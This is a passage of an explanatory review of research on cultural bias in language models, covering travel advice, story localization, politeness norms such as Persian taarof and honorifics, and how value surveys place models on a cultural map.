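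Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, collected 280 answers from Google's PaLM 2 to travel prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" Cities in Southern Europe appeared in 49 per cent of the answers, and cities in Western Europe and in East Asia in 41 per cent each. Eight of the world's 22 regions never appeared, including Central, West and East Africa, Central Asia and the Caribbean. Cities in South Asia appeared mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey.

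PaLM 2 is now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But East Asia appeared often, as it did in CROQ, so "Western bias" is a poor description of which places get mentioned. Japan is mentioned often in both studies, while Australia and New Zealand appeared in only 3 per cent of the travel answers. The places missing from the travel advice are mostly in Africa, Central Asia, the Pacific and the Caribbean. "Western" better describes the outputs' point of view, which is harder to measure.

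### Descriptions of cities

When a user names a place, a model can describe it differently depending on the language of the question. *MAKIEval* (2025) compared the dishes, people and other cultural items that models named when asked about the same countries in different languages. Even for the larger models, agreement between languages was only around 0.2, where 1 would mean identical lists. ChatGPT's lists of foods agreed more between pairs of European languages, and between Japanese and Korean.

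Qadri and colleagues studied which aspects of a place appear in a model's descriptions. They had PaLM describe 50 cities and paid raters to mark the themes in 2,500 descriptions. Eight of the ten cities with the most references to culture, such as art, architecture and museums, were in the West, and nine of the ten with the fewest were in Africa or Asia. By contrast, seven of the ten cities with the most references to the economy were African or Asian. The researchers connect this with Western media's old habit of treating Europe as the home of civilisation and Africa as a development problem.

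The model's descriptions of African cities mentioned the economy more often than its descriptions of cities on any other continent, and culture less often than for cities in Europe and the Americas. But it didn't describe African cities mainly in economic terms, as raters found culture in 21 per cent of these descriptions and the economy in 20 per cent. All the raters were in India, and they may have missed some cultural references to places they didn't know.

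### The same story with different names

Stories give a model more freedom than a city description. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) generated 11,800 stories with GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries, using a prompt that specified only length and nationality. In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city for her small home town, finds the community in trouble, organises an event that revives it, and decides to stay. In Norwegian stories, the protagonist is often a girl who meets forest spirits, who warn her that the village has lost its balance with nature. In one Ghanaian story, smartphones have made young people forget their traditions, and the hero organises a festival and teaches everyone the old dances.

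These stories contain almost no romance or real conflict. Some Indian protagonists do want to leave their village for an education, but many come back. The national details are mostly those a tourist would know, such as fjords for Norway. Rettberg and Wigers suggest that a model trained on a local newspaper from a fjord town would connect the word "fjord" with ferries, bridges and factories.

Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, developed a way to measure this. They call it "templated localization" when a writer inserts names, foods and places into a story that could happen anywhere, and "holistic localization" when culture also shapes the plot and values. Five models wrote children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. The method has two steps:

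1. Score every word by how strongly it goes with one nationality, as "Arjun" does with India. Train a classifier to guess the nationality from the story, then mask the highest-scoring words until its guesses are no better than chance.
2. Compare what is left. If the stories share a template, masking the national words should make stories for different countries more alike, and by more than masking random words would.

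The classifier was almost always right about the intact stories by GPT-4o mini, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers masked the top 11 per cent of words. For the other models, they had to mask between 9 and 17 per cent. The masked stories were also more alike than the originals. Phrases such as "there lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, and a child "became a role model" in stories for 192 of them.

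The second step is weaker evidence than the first. Two GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic for different countries shared 1.6 per cent of their four-word sequences before masking and 2.1 per cent afterwards. Two stories from the same country shared 2.5 per cent after masking. The national difference is therefore small, but the overlap is also small, so readers would not notice a common template from the wording alone. Rettberg and Wigers provide better evidence for a shared plot because they read stories, though they did so closely for only a few countries.

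Neither study includes stories by human authors. Rettberg and Wigers point out that the American Hallmark channel was producing very similar films long before language models could write. Templated localization can also be the right choice, for instance when a teacher wants a version of the same story that pupils elsewhere will recognise. It is a problem when someone asks for a Ghanaian story and gets a generic one with Ghanaian names, because that reduces Ghanaian storytelling to decoration. A writer quoted in *Fabula* (2026), a study of AI tools for fiction, asked a model to make a character Muslim, and the model added only a generic Muslim name.

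Asking a model for more authentic answers doesn't always help. Chang and colleagues told the model to avoid "tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes", and 17 of its 20 Indian metaphors for death described a clay pot shattering and the air inside rejoining the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, so it is neither false nor shallow. Most of the Chinese metaphors described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. When the prompt named no culture, the metaphors were much more varied. The model seems to have had one excellent answer for each country and given it almost every time, which makes over a billion people appear to think about death in a single way.

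Bhatt and colleagues also checked the national words against a list of known stereotypes, and report that for 19 countries, mostly in the Global South, the matching words were offensive on average. The problem is probably smaller than this suggests, because few words matched. Even for Australia, which had the most matches in the GPT-4o mini stories, fewer than 2 per cent of the national words were on the list. Three people rated each stereotype, so a single matching word would give an exact multiple of a third. All ten of the highest scores for GPT-4o mini fit this pattern, so a score such as Tunisia's may depend on one word.

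### What local readers notice

Word counts can't show whether a story describes a place accurately, so in *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked people who live there. They first had 24 people from across India comment on stories GPT-4 had written about their home regions, and sorted the complaints into seven categories. Then 108 annotators from 71 Indian cities, towns and villages marked errors in 540 stories by six newer models, in English and 13 Indian languages.

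Some of the mistakes were plain errors of fact or logic. One story described Latur, a drought-prone district, as agriculturally prosperous, and another had a character visit a Hindu temple and meet its priest, Father Thomas. Other mistakes took local knowledge to spot. A story about Amritsar placed stalls selling chicken tikka near the Golden Temple, where selling meat would violate religious custom. Participants also objected to details that were accurate but overused, such as filter coffee in every South Indian kitchen. One participant concluded, "I would say the writer is not from India."

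The annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88 per cent of the stories, and an average of 5.4 per story. These figures include spelling mistakes, bad grammar and plot holes. In the English stories, outright cultural inaccuracies were the most common category, at 0.8 per story of about 1,000 words. Each story had only one annotator, whose task was to look for faults. Nobody marked stories by human writers in the same way, though they would presumably also make some mistakes when writing about parts of their country they don't come from.

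The comparisons within the study are more reliable than the total. Stories in the languages with the least digital text had about four times as many errors as English ones, mostly errors of language. Stories set in small towns had about one more error than stories set in big cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 4.5 per cent of its cultural references wrong, compared with 11.4 per cent for Aya 32B, an open model designed to be multicultural. Llama 3.3 had the fewest errors per story, but it also mentioned about half as many cultural items as Gemini did, so a developer who only counted errors would favour models that leave out cultural details.

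Bhagat and colleagues then turned the marked errors into quiz questions, which the models answered correctly 77 per cent of the time in English and 60 per cent in the Indian languages. So in many cases a model can state the right fact when asked but doesn't use it when writing a story. More factual training data might not fix this. Stronger models may already do better, since the gap between Gemini and Aya is large, but *TALES*, the other story studies and CROQ didn't test any models released in 2026.

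### Dishes, names and stereotypes

Another approach is to hold the sentence constant and change one word. In 2024, Tarek Naous and colleagues built CAMeL, a benchmark in Arabic, and found that models often favoured Western names, foods and places over Arab ones. The follow-up by Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, covers nine Asian languages with 19,530 such entities and 2,173 sentences taken from social media. One Korean sentence says that the writer absolutely has to try [blank] on a trip to Korea. The researchers fill the blank with an Asian entity and then with a Western one, and record which the model considers more probable. With N Asian and M Western entities, the Cultural Bias Score is

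(number of pairs in which the Western entity is more probable) / (N × M).

Since only a local entity makes sense in these sentences, Naous and colleagues expected scores of 0 to 5 per cent. The four models they tested mostly scored 30 to 40 per cent. A model with no preference would score 50, so the models did favour the local entity, but far less than they should have. Scores were only slightly higher for sentences that fit any culture, such as one about what the writer will eat today, so mentioning Korea barely changed which entity the model favoured.

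But these probabilities don't necessarily predict what a model would say in an answer. The score multiplies the probabilities of the pieces that make up a word, so it penalises long or rare words from any culture. A model that ranks lasagne above an obscure Korean drink might still never suggest lasagne to a visitor to Seoul. The benchmark's other tests gave mixed results, and its results overall don't show a consistent preference for the West. When the models had to pick out an entity from a paragraph, they were usually more accurate with Asian entities than with Western ones. When judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, Llama and Gemma tended to link Western entities with negative feeling, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often linked Asian ones with positive feeling.

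*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study that tests whether models capture how cultures relate to one another. Researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries in nine domains, including food, religion and currency, then worked out which countries each model treated as similar in each domain. Currencies have little in common from one country to the next, but neighbouring countries share staples and cooking styles, so their cuisines should form clusters. All eight models treated food like currency, as though each country's cooking were unique to it.

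That is a subtle stereotype, because a model can name every national dish correctly and still fail to show that countries in a region eat many of the same things. The human comparison only partly supports this. Eighty people ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, and they also put national dishes near currency. But the survey seems to have asked about variation rather than clusters, so the case for clusters depends more on what we know about food than on the survey. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the tests were in English.

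A model's reply can also rest on a harmful assumption that users in one country would recognise but outsiders might not. *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) contains 152 short dialogues written around stereotypes common in Japan. In one, a student wants help greeting a white exchange student, and the two possible replies offer a greeting in English or in Japanese. The English reply counts as biased because it rests on the assumption that a white person speaks English. Nine Japanese-language models chose the unbiased reply 23 per cent of the time on average, while human annotators chose it 91 per cent of the time.

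A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, but the score of 23 per cent comes from dialogues selected to be hard for a strong model. The researchers kept a dialogue only if GPT-4o chose the biased reply, and they rewrote it up to three times to make that happen. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models stereotype people in everyday use. The same nine models mostly scored between 50 and 80 per cent or more on three Japanese tests adapted from English ones. Shiotani and colleagues conclude that adapted tests miss Japanese stereotypes. That is plausible, but the adapted tests also weren't limited to hard cases in this way, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

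### When is an omission erasure?

Much of this evidence concerns omissions, such as African cities missing from travel advice or a Ghanaian story without a Ghanaian plot. Researchers often call these omissions erasure. Liu and colleagues propose a definition of erasure with six parts, all of which a researcher has to specify. The table applies this definition to an example from *TALES*. A GPT-4 story about a wedding in Kolkata used the general Indian term "rangoli" for the decorative art, where a local reader expected the Bengali "alpana".

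| Part | What it asks | The Kolkata wedding |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what disappears? | Alpana, a regional art |
| Object of analysis | Where does it disappear? | The description of the decorations |
| Base knowledge | What should the output reflect? | Wedding customs in Kolkata |
| Background conditions | Which undesirable pattern might the output repeat? | Presenting one version of Indian custom as everyone's |
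| Alternative | What would a better output contain? | The same sentence with "alpana" |
| De-emphasis | How does the output play the target down by comparison? | A general term replaces the regional one |

The background conditions make "rangoli" a candidate for erasure rather than only an imprecise word, because other systems have made similar substitutions. Image generators, for example, showed only North Indian ceremonies for an Indian bride. Someone who disagrees can dispute specifically whether this pattern exists or whether it does any harm. The definition can also be applied to a single output, whereas most studies of erasure look for patterns across many.

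Filling in the same table for the travel recommendations is harder. The target could be Central Africa, which PaLM 2 never recommended, and Qadri and colleagues describe the background conditions in detail, but the better alternative is unclear. Each region could get an equal share of recommendations, or a share in proportion to its population, its museums or its number of visitors. These standards give very different answers, and a count of zero doesn't help to choose between them. Liu and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier study, which compared how readily a model adds a country's name after "I am from" to that country's share of the world's English speakers. They see no obvious reason why the two should match.

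The argument is stronger for city descriptions. Liu and colleagues infer that Qadri and colleagues' alternative is to give every place an equal amount of cultural information. That standard is reasonable for descriptions, because every city has a culture and a sentence about music in Kinshasa doesn't require saying less about Paris, but in a travel recommendation, naming one city usually means leaving out another.

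Cultures can be erased even when their region appears often in a model's outputs. Northern Europe appeared in 28 per cent of PaLM 2's recommendations, but the city was London every time.

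## Do models follow politeness norms other than Western ones?

Whenever a model addresses someone or writes on their behalf, it adopts a manner, and one that is polite in English can be impolite in another language or culture. Linguists often analyse politeness using the idea of face, which the sociologist Erving Goffman developed in the 1950s. Face is the public image that a person claims in an encounter and relies on others to uphold.

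Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on this idea. In their account, people want others to approve of them and also want to be free to act as they like. Many ordinary acts threaten one of these wants, and a request intrudes on the listener's freedom. Someone who needs a car can ask bluntly ("Lend me your car"), appeal to friendship ("Come on, we're mates"), apologise and soften ("I'm sorry to ask, but could I possibly...") or only hint ("Mine has broken down again"). The choice depends on how heavy the threat is:

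W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act counts as an imposition in their culture. Speakers choose a more cautious strategy when the threat is greater. Brown and Levinson accepted that cultures weigh these factors differently but thought the strategies were universal.

The linguist Sachiko Ide objected in 1989 that much Japanese politeness isn't strategic. "Hana da" and "hana desu" both mean "It's a flower". The speaker isn't asking the listener for anything, so there is no threat to soften, but still has to choose between a plain and a polite ending, largely according to rank and setting. Ide called this *wakimae*, usually translated as "discernment". If she is right, learning to soften requests in English gives a model only part of what it needs to be polite in Japanese.

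### Grammar that ranks people

Hindi speakers have to make a similar choice when they talk about someone else. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "She is a doctor". A Hindi speaker can say "ve chikitsak hain", with a plural pronoun and verb that show respect, or "vah chikitsak hai", which doesn't show it. The English sentence doesn't indicate which to use, so a translator has to judge the doctor's standing.

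Javanese has four main speech levels. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a sentence about a woman called Srini eating a vegetable dish from a folded leaf.

| Level | Typical listener | "ate" | "her plate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | An equal, or someone of lower status | mangan | ajange |
| Ngoko alus | Someone of slightly higher status, informally | dhahar | ambenge |
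| Krama | A stranger, or someone of higher status | nedha | ajangipun |
| Krama alus | Someone of much higher status | dhahar | ambengipun |

The ending changes from "-e" to "-ipun" to show respect for the listener, whereas "dhahar" honours Srini. So the speaker ranks both the listener and the person they are talking about.

A student who tells a teacher in ngoko that the exam starts at nine slights the teacher, even though the information is correct. Speakers of these languages show through the verb whether they accept the listener's standing, so listeners notice when a sign of respect is missing. But the respectful form also marks inequality, as "kindly" does in the Indian email, because the teacher may answer in ngoko.

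### The taxi driver's offer

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a test with 450 role-play scenarios about taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness. In the paper's example, a taxi driver in Iran turns down the fare with the words "Be my guest this time." A visitor might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as taarof and insist on paying. The researchers identified 30 types of taarof in academic and cultural references, wrote 100 scenarios and used GPT-4 to generate variations. Five native speakers reviewed the results.

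About 70 per cent of the scenarios call for taarof. In one, a boss who is getting coffee offers an employee a cup, and the employee should at first decline. In the rest of the scenarios, taarof would be a mistake. For example, when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, declining could seem disrespectful. The model plays one of the characters and writes a single reply. GPT-4 then judges whether the reply meets a written expectation, and its verdicts matched human ones in 94 per cent of a sample of 50.

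Sadr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 further trained on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people in three groups of eleven.

| Who replied | Correct where taarof fits (%) | Correct where it doesn't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
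| The five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models' high scores in the last column are weak evidence of skill. A model that took every offer literally and always spoke directly would also score well there, even if it couldn't tell the two kinds of situation apart. Across all the scenarios, a model that always performed taarof would get roughly 70 per cent right, whereas the five models got between 52 and 56 per cent.

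In situations that call for taarof, the best model did about as well as the non-Iranians, so the models made roughly the mistakes an outsider would. Native speakers also departed from the written norm almost a fifth of the time. Perhaps the literature describes taarof as stricter than it is in practice, or Iranians disagree about some of these situations.

The models were usually polite even when they failed to meet Persian expectations. A standard politeness classifier from Intel rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met those expectations. When a fellow student praised its handwriting in one scenario, the model thanked the student and said it had been practising a lot, when it should have played the compliment down. Models did best with gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also call for refusing a gift at first.

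The models scored higher when Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian. On scenarios where taarof fits, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude gained 25.2, while Llama 3 and Dorna gained only 11 to 13. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts barely changed the three larger models' scores. So these models could often produce taarof but mostly didn't in English, even when the prompt set the scene in Iran. Someone who asks in English how to behave at a dinner in Tehran probably needs to hear about taarof more than someone who asks in Persian, though one could argue that a conversation in English calls for English manners.

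Sadr and colleagues also wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the gender of the person speaking to the model. GPT-4o gave the expected reply 43.6 per cent of the time to women and 30.9 per cent of the time to men. For Claude, the figures were 46.4 and 32.7 per cent. Some research suggests that Iranians use more taarof with women, so part of the gap may reflect real practice.

The models' explanations are more troubling than the gap. GPT-4o declined a female colleague's offer to share her lunch because it wasn't appropriate "given our genders". In a restaurant, it insisted on paying because this was customary for the man, although the prompt hadn't specified the gender of the model's character. Taarof requires both declining the lunch and insisting on paying, so replies like these can count as correct. But the explanations attribute to Iranians a rule about men and women that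 has nothing to do with taarof. Some of the non-Iranian participants reasoned the same way.

### Can training teach it?

Adding twelve worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 3's score on scenarios that call for taarof from 37.2 to 57.6 per cent. Sadr and colleagues then trained the model on 345 scenarios from the full set and tested it on the other 105. Supervised fine-tuning brought the score to 59.0 per cent, and direct preference optimization brought it to 79.5 per cent, close to the native speakers' 81.8.

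The model's score on the remaining scenarios rose from 63.0 to 70.4 per cent, which suggests that this training did not just teach it to refuse everything. The evidence is weak, though, because the rise amounts to only two more correct answers out of 27. GPT-4 also both wrote some of the training answers and judged the results, so the model may have partly learned to give answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

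Some of the improved replies seem formulaic. When a friend offered to pay for popcorn at a cinema, the trained model objected, "You're a guest in our home, it's the least I can do," and the judge accepted the reply. Real taarof also takes several turns. A Persian guest may refuse food twice and accept the third offer, but TaarofBench scores only one reply, so a model that would never accept could still pass.

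*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), a paper on how to assess cultural alignment, argues that TaarofBench is too narrow for that purpose. This is fair if someone treats the score as a measure of how well a model handles Persian culture as a whole, but it doesn't weaken the finding about taarof.

*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) presents a newer, broader Persian test of 81 customs and superstitions, including taarof. Each custom has one statement in which somebody follows it and one in which somebody breaks it, which exposes any model that always gives the same answer. Gemma 3 12B accepted 92 per cent of the appropriate behaviours but rejected only 31 per cent of the violations. Models approved of both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort.

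Extra training on Persian text didn't fix this. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63 per cent of the appropriate behaviours and rejected 73 per cent of the violations. Dorna2, its Persian version, accepted 91 per cent of the appropriate behaviours but rejected only 30 per cent of the violations. Average accuracy fell from 68 to 60.5 per cent, and the main change was that the model accepted more behaviours of both kinds. All seven models in this study were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the TaarofBench models date from 2024, so neither study shows how well the leading models of 2026 handle taarof.

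### Tests of honorifics

Researchers have tested models on honorifics in several languages, and the results depend heavily on the task. Farhansyah and colleagues asked models to identify the speech level of 4,024 Javanese sentences. GPT-4o got 53.5 per cent right. A simple program that looked words up in a dictionary got 88.4 per cent on a held-out part of the same collection, so the words alone usually indicate the speech level.

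Farhansyah and colleagues describe a bias towards ngoko, the informal level. But GPT-4o's precision and recall imply that it assigned about 41 per cent of the sentences to ngoko and about as many to krama alus, the most refined level, which made up only 15 per cent. It never correctly identified ngoko alus. It seems to have detected whether a sentence was respectful, but not how respectful it was.

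The models also wrote short dialogues between people whose status was specified, such as a student and a teacher. The first speaker used the right level in only 41 to 49 per cent of the dialogues, and the second in 55 to 60 per cent. Adding a guide to the four levels to the prompt did not reliably help.

Korean verb endings mark the speaker's relationship to the listener. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles, two of which are falling out of use. In *LoCar*, a study by BMW and the university KAIST, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models as in-car assistants and told them which of three styles to use. The models were generally polite but often confused *haeyo*, the everyday polite style, with the more formal *hapsyo*. That matters to a carmaker that wants a consistent voice, but it would offend a driver much less than being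 addressed by a stranger in *hae*, the casual style.

Producing text in a requested style is also an old problem. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) describes a politeness setting for English-to-Korean translation that produced the right form for 70 to 80 per cent of about 50 sentences. It is harder to work out which style the situation calls for when nobody specifies one.

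Language models used as judges can share the weaknesses of the models they assess. Jeong and colleagues found that model judges agreed with people about Korean honorifics at a rate of only 0.69, which rose to 0.94 with an added rule that checked verb endings. Indirect politeness is harder to check by rule. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a model judge labelling English feedback on performances such as recitals caught all 31 blunt remarks but only one of 14 hints. The researchers point out that "It was interesting" reads as a hint only to someone who knows that the speaker disliked the performance, which the human labellers knew and the judge did not.

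Models writing in Japanese can use correct grammar but the wrong form of address. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) tested GPT-4.5 on translating English work emails into Japanese. The translations dropped most pronouns and used honorific verb forms, as Japanese writers would. But with a plain prompt, the model kept people's first names and added "-san" or "-sama", where Japanese business etiquette requires a supervisor's family name and job title. More specific prompts brought the forms of address closer to Japanese practice. *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on emails across six kinds of status relationship and also reports that they miss cultural nuances.

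Words for relatives can encode rank too. In Hindi, a father's elder brother is *tau* and his younger brother is *chacha*, but both are "uncle" in English. In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) asked five open models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Korean and Tamil, with the exact relationship stated in the prompt. GLM-5.1 used an accepted term 72 per cent of the time, Kimi-K2.6 49 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 35 per cent. Given four options, GPT-OSS picked the right term 91 per cent of the time, though the wrong options were fairly easy to rule out.

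The scoring was strict, and some responses failed only because they were in the wrong script or used valid regional words missing from the list. But about half of the failures contained a different kinship term. In Hindi, the models scored 43 points higher on average for relatives on the father's side than for the matching relatives on the mother's side, and GPT-OSS addressed a maternal grandmother as *dadiji*, the term for a father's mother. The gap was only about 3 points for GLM-5.1, so not all current models have this weakness.

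### Whose usage is the standard?

All these tests need a standard of correct usage, but that usage may itself be unfair. Mukherjee and colleagues used GPT-4o to label honorifics in 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Bengali Wikipedia articles. About 78 per cent of the Hindi articles and 87 per cent of the Bengali ones used honorifics for their subject. In Hindi, about 82 per cent of men received honorifics, compared with 68 per cent of women. The gap was smaller in Bengali. The education campaigner Malala Yousafzai, for instance, received honorifics in Bengali but not in Hindi. Writers in both languages also tended not to use honorifics for foreigners.

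A model that copied Hindi Wikipedia would therefore show women less respect than men. When GPT-4o wrote about people without being given a name, it drew weaker distinctions by gender, fame and age than Wikipedia does. The model would score worse on a test of cultural fit as a result, but the weaker distinction by gender looks like an improvement. The study's broader comparison, which suggests that models overuse honorifics in Bengali and underuse them in Hindi, is hard to rely on because the paper swaps the two languages' Wikipedia figures at that point.

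### Does anyone want this from a machine?

Many users may not want ritual politeness from software. A chatbot can't be embarrassed, a driver wants a short answer, and an Iranian who finds taarof tiring with relatives may be glad to skip it with a machine. Taarof can also put pressure on people to do things they don't want to do. In one TaarofBench scenario, a guest is full, but the host offers chocolate and says, "I won't take no for an answer." A non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" An assistant that treated its users' refusals as ritual would sometimes override a real one, which is worse than seeming brusque.

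*Agentic Large Language Models* observes that people respond to politeness from machines and use it to negotiate trust with them. That suggests a machine's manners matter, but not that Persian speakers want it to perform taarof. Sadr and colleagues measured how people reply to each other, so researchers would have to ask Persian speakers separately how they want a chatbot to reply.

The objection seems right about taarof when the model speaks only for itself. It is weaker for honorifics, because Korean verb endings show a level of politeness and a Korean car assistant has to choose one. A single polite style for every driver would probably be enough, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess anyone's rank.

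The objection is weakest when the model's words go to another person. If a man uses a model to write his uncle a birthday message, and it addresses the uncle by his younger brother's title, the uncle will blame his nephew and not the software. When a taxi driver refuses payment out of taarof, a translation app doesn't need to perform taarof itself, but the passenger does need to know that the driver still expects to be paid.

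## Whose values do models express, and can this be measured?

A model can address someone with the correct honorific and then give advice based on standards that few people around them share. When a user asks whether to leave an unhappy marriage, any useful answer has to weigh the user's wishes against duties to family and perhaps to religion. If a model's answers consistently favour one side, researchers say that it expresses certain values, a phrase that doesn't imply the model believes anything.

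### A map of values

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981, and the European Values Study shares many of its questions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used such surveys to draw a map of the world's cultures. The map uses ten measures, on subjects such as happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, abortion and the importance of God.

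The horizontal axis of the map runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The vertical axis runs from traditional values to secular ones, which put less weight on religion, authority and the traditional family. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how countries are placed on the map. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers on which respondents differ most, reduces each person's ten answers to two coordinates. Each country's position is a weighted average of its respondents' coordinates.

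To place a model on the map, researchers put the same questions to it and process its answers in the same way. If the model lies at (x_m, y_m) and a country at (x_c, y_c), the distance between them is

d = √((x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²)

In an invented example, a model lies at (2.0, 1.0), country A at (1.4, 0.2) and country B at (−1.0, −3.0). The model's distance from A is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, and its distance from B is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so its answers resemble A's much more than B's.

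The best-known study of this kind, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024), compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. All five gave answers like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's distance from Finland was 0.20, compared with 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana.

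The prompt in this study, which began "You are an average human being" or a close variant, makes the result harder to interpret. A model might respond with its default opinions, or it might estimate what an average human thinks. In the second case, an answer typical of Finland is a factual mistake about the world's population, and weaker evidence of what the model would advise. Tao and colleagues warn that although people's answers to these surveys correlate with their behaviour, we can't assume the same of a model.

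### How much depends on the question?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether models' answers change when a question is presented differently but its meaning stays the same. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four possible answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The researchers reversed the order of the options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

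Part of this contrast arises because a country's figure is an average over many people, so it changes smoothly, whereas a model gives one answer at a time, and the smallest possible change on a four-point scale is 0.33. People's answers also depend on how a survey presents its options. But to show which country a model resembles, a measurement has to distinguish countries that differ by about 0.1, and it can't do that if reversing the order of the options changes the result this much.

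Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original researchers had made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when Khan and colleagues used a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added the option "No preference", the model chose it in every comparison.

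Economists routinely use forced choice. An indifferent respondent should pick each side about equally often, so a consistent lean seems to be some evidence against indifference. But it doesn't show that the lean would affect a model's answers when the model is free not to choose, as it is in most conversations. A neutral answer may also misrepresent the model's values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that explicit questions about values can trigger a model's safety training and hide its preferences.

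Some apparent values may only be habits in how models answer questions. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites an experiment with a personality questionnaire in which models tended to agree with both. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models with people and attributes the models' apparent consistency to this kind of response bias. These results are mostly about personality, but value surveys use similar rating scales.

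Even the way a program picks words from a model's predictions can affect measurements of the model's values. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) had a Mistral model reason briefly before each answer. When the program picked words at random according to their probability, the model's answers were about as close to American averages as those of Western countries are to one another. When it always picked the most probable word, the model's answers were further from American averages than Iranians' answers are.

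### What survives the criticism

The most direct follow-up to both Tao and Khan is Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026). They put the ten map questions to 12 models with 30 introductions that were neutral, friendly or combative. A change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o lay from the average country in the study by Tao and colleagues. Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, moved by only 0.1.

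For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first term is how much the answer varies when the same prompt is repeated, the second is how much it varies between introductions, and the third is how much the models' average answers differ. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent). For GPT-4o, it exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions.

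This ratio is a good test of whether we can tell two models apart but a poor test of whether models differ from a country, because its "signal" is the spread among models. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the spread would be tiny and the ratio high, even though the models really did differ greatly from Jordan.

On that broader question, the older result held up. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including four from China, fell in the self-expression half of the map. The invented example shows how this can be true even though exact positions are unreliable. If a change of tone moved the model 2.4 units straight towards country B, it would be 1.4 from A and 2.6 from B, still closer to A. So it is credible that GPT-4o's answers are far from Jordanian opinion, but a claim that they are closer to Finland's than to the Netherlands' would mean little.

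The researchers couldn't place the other two models because both refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B did not rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, did not answer the question about national pride. Cultures disagree strongly about these subjects, so a more cautious model is harder to measure. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the Western lean reflects the survey method at least as much as the training data. Their experiment can't settle this because they asked every question in English.

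Everyday tasks provide similar evidence. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that reordering multiple-choice options substantially changed the choices of all six models tested, but no order made their choices resemble people's. A measurement that changes with option order can therefore still support the conclusion that models and people differ.

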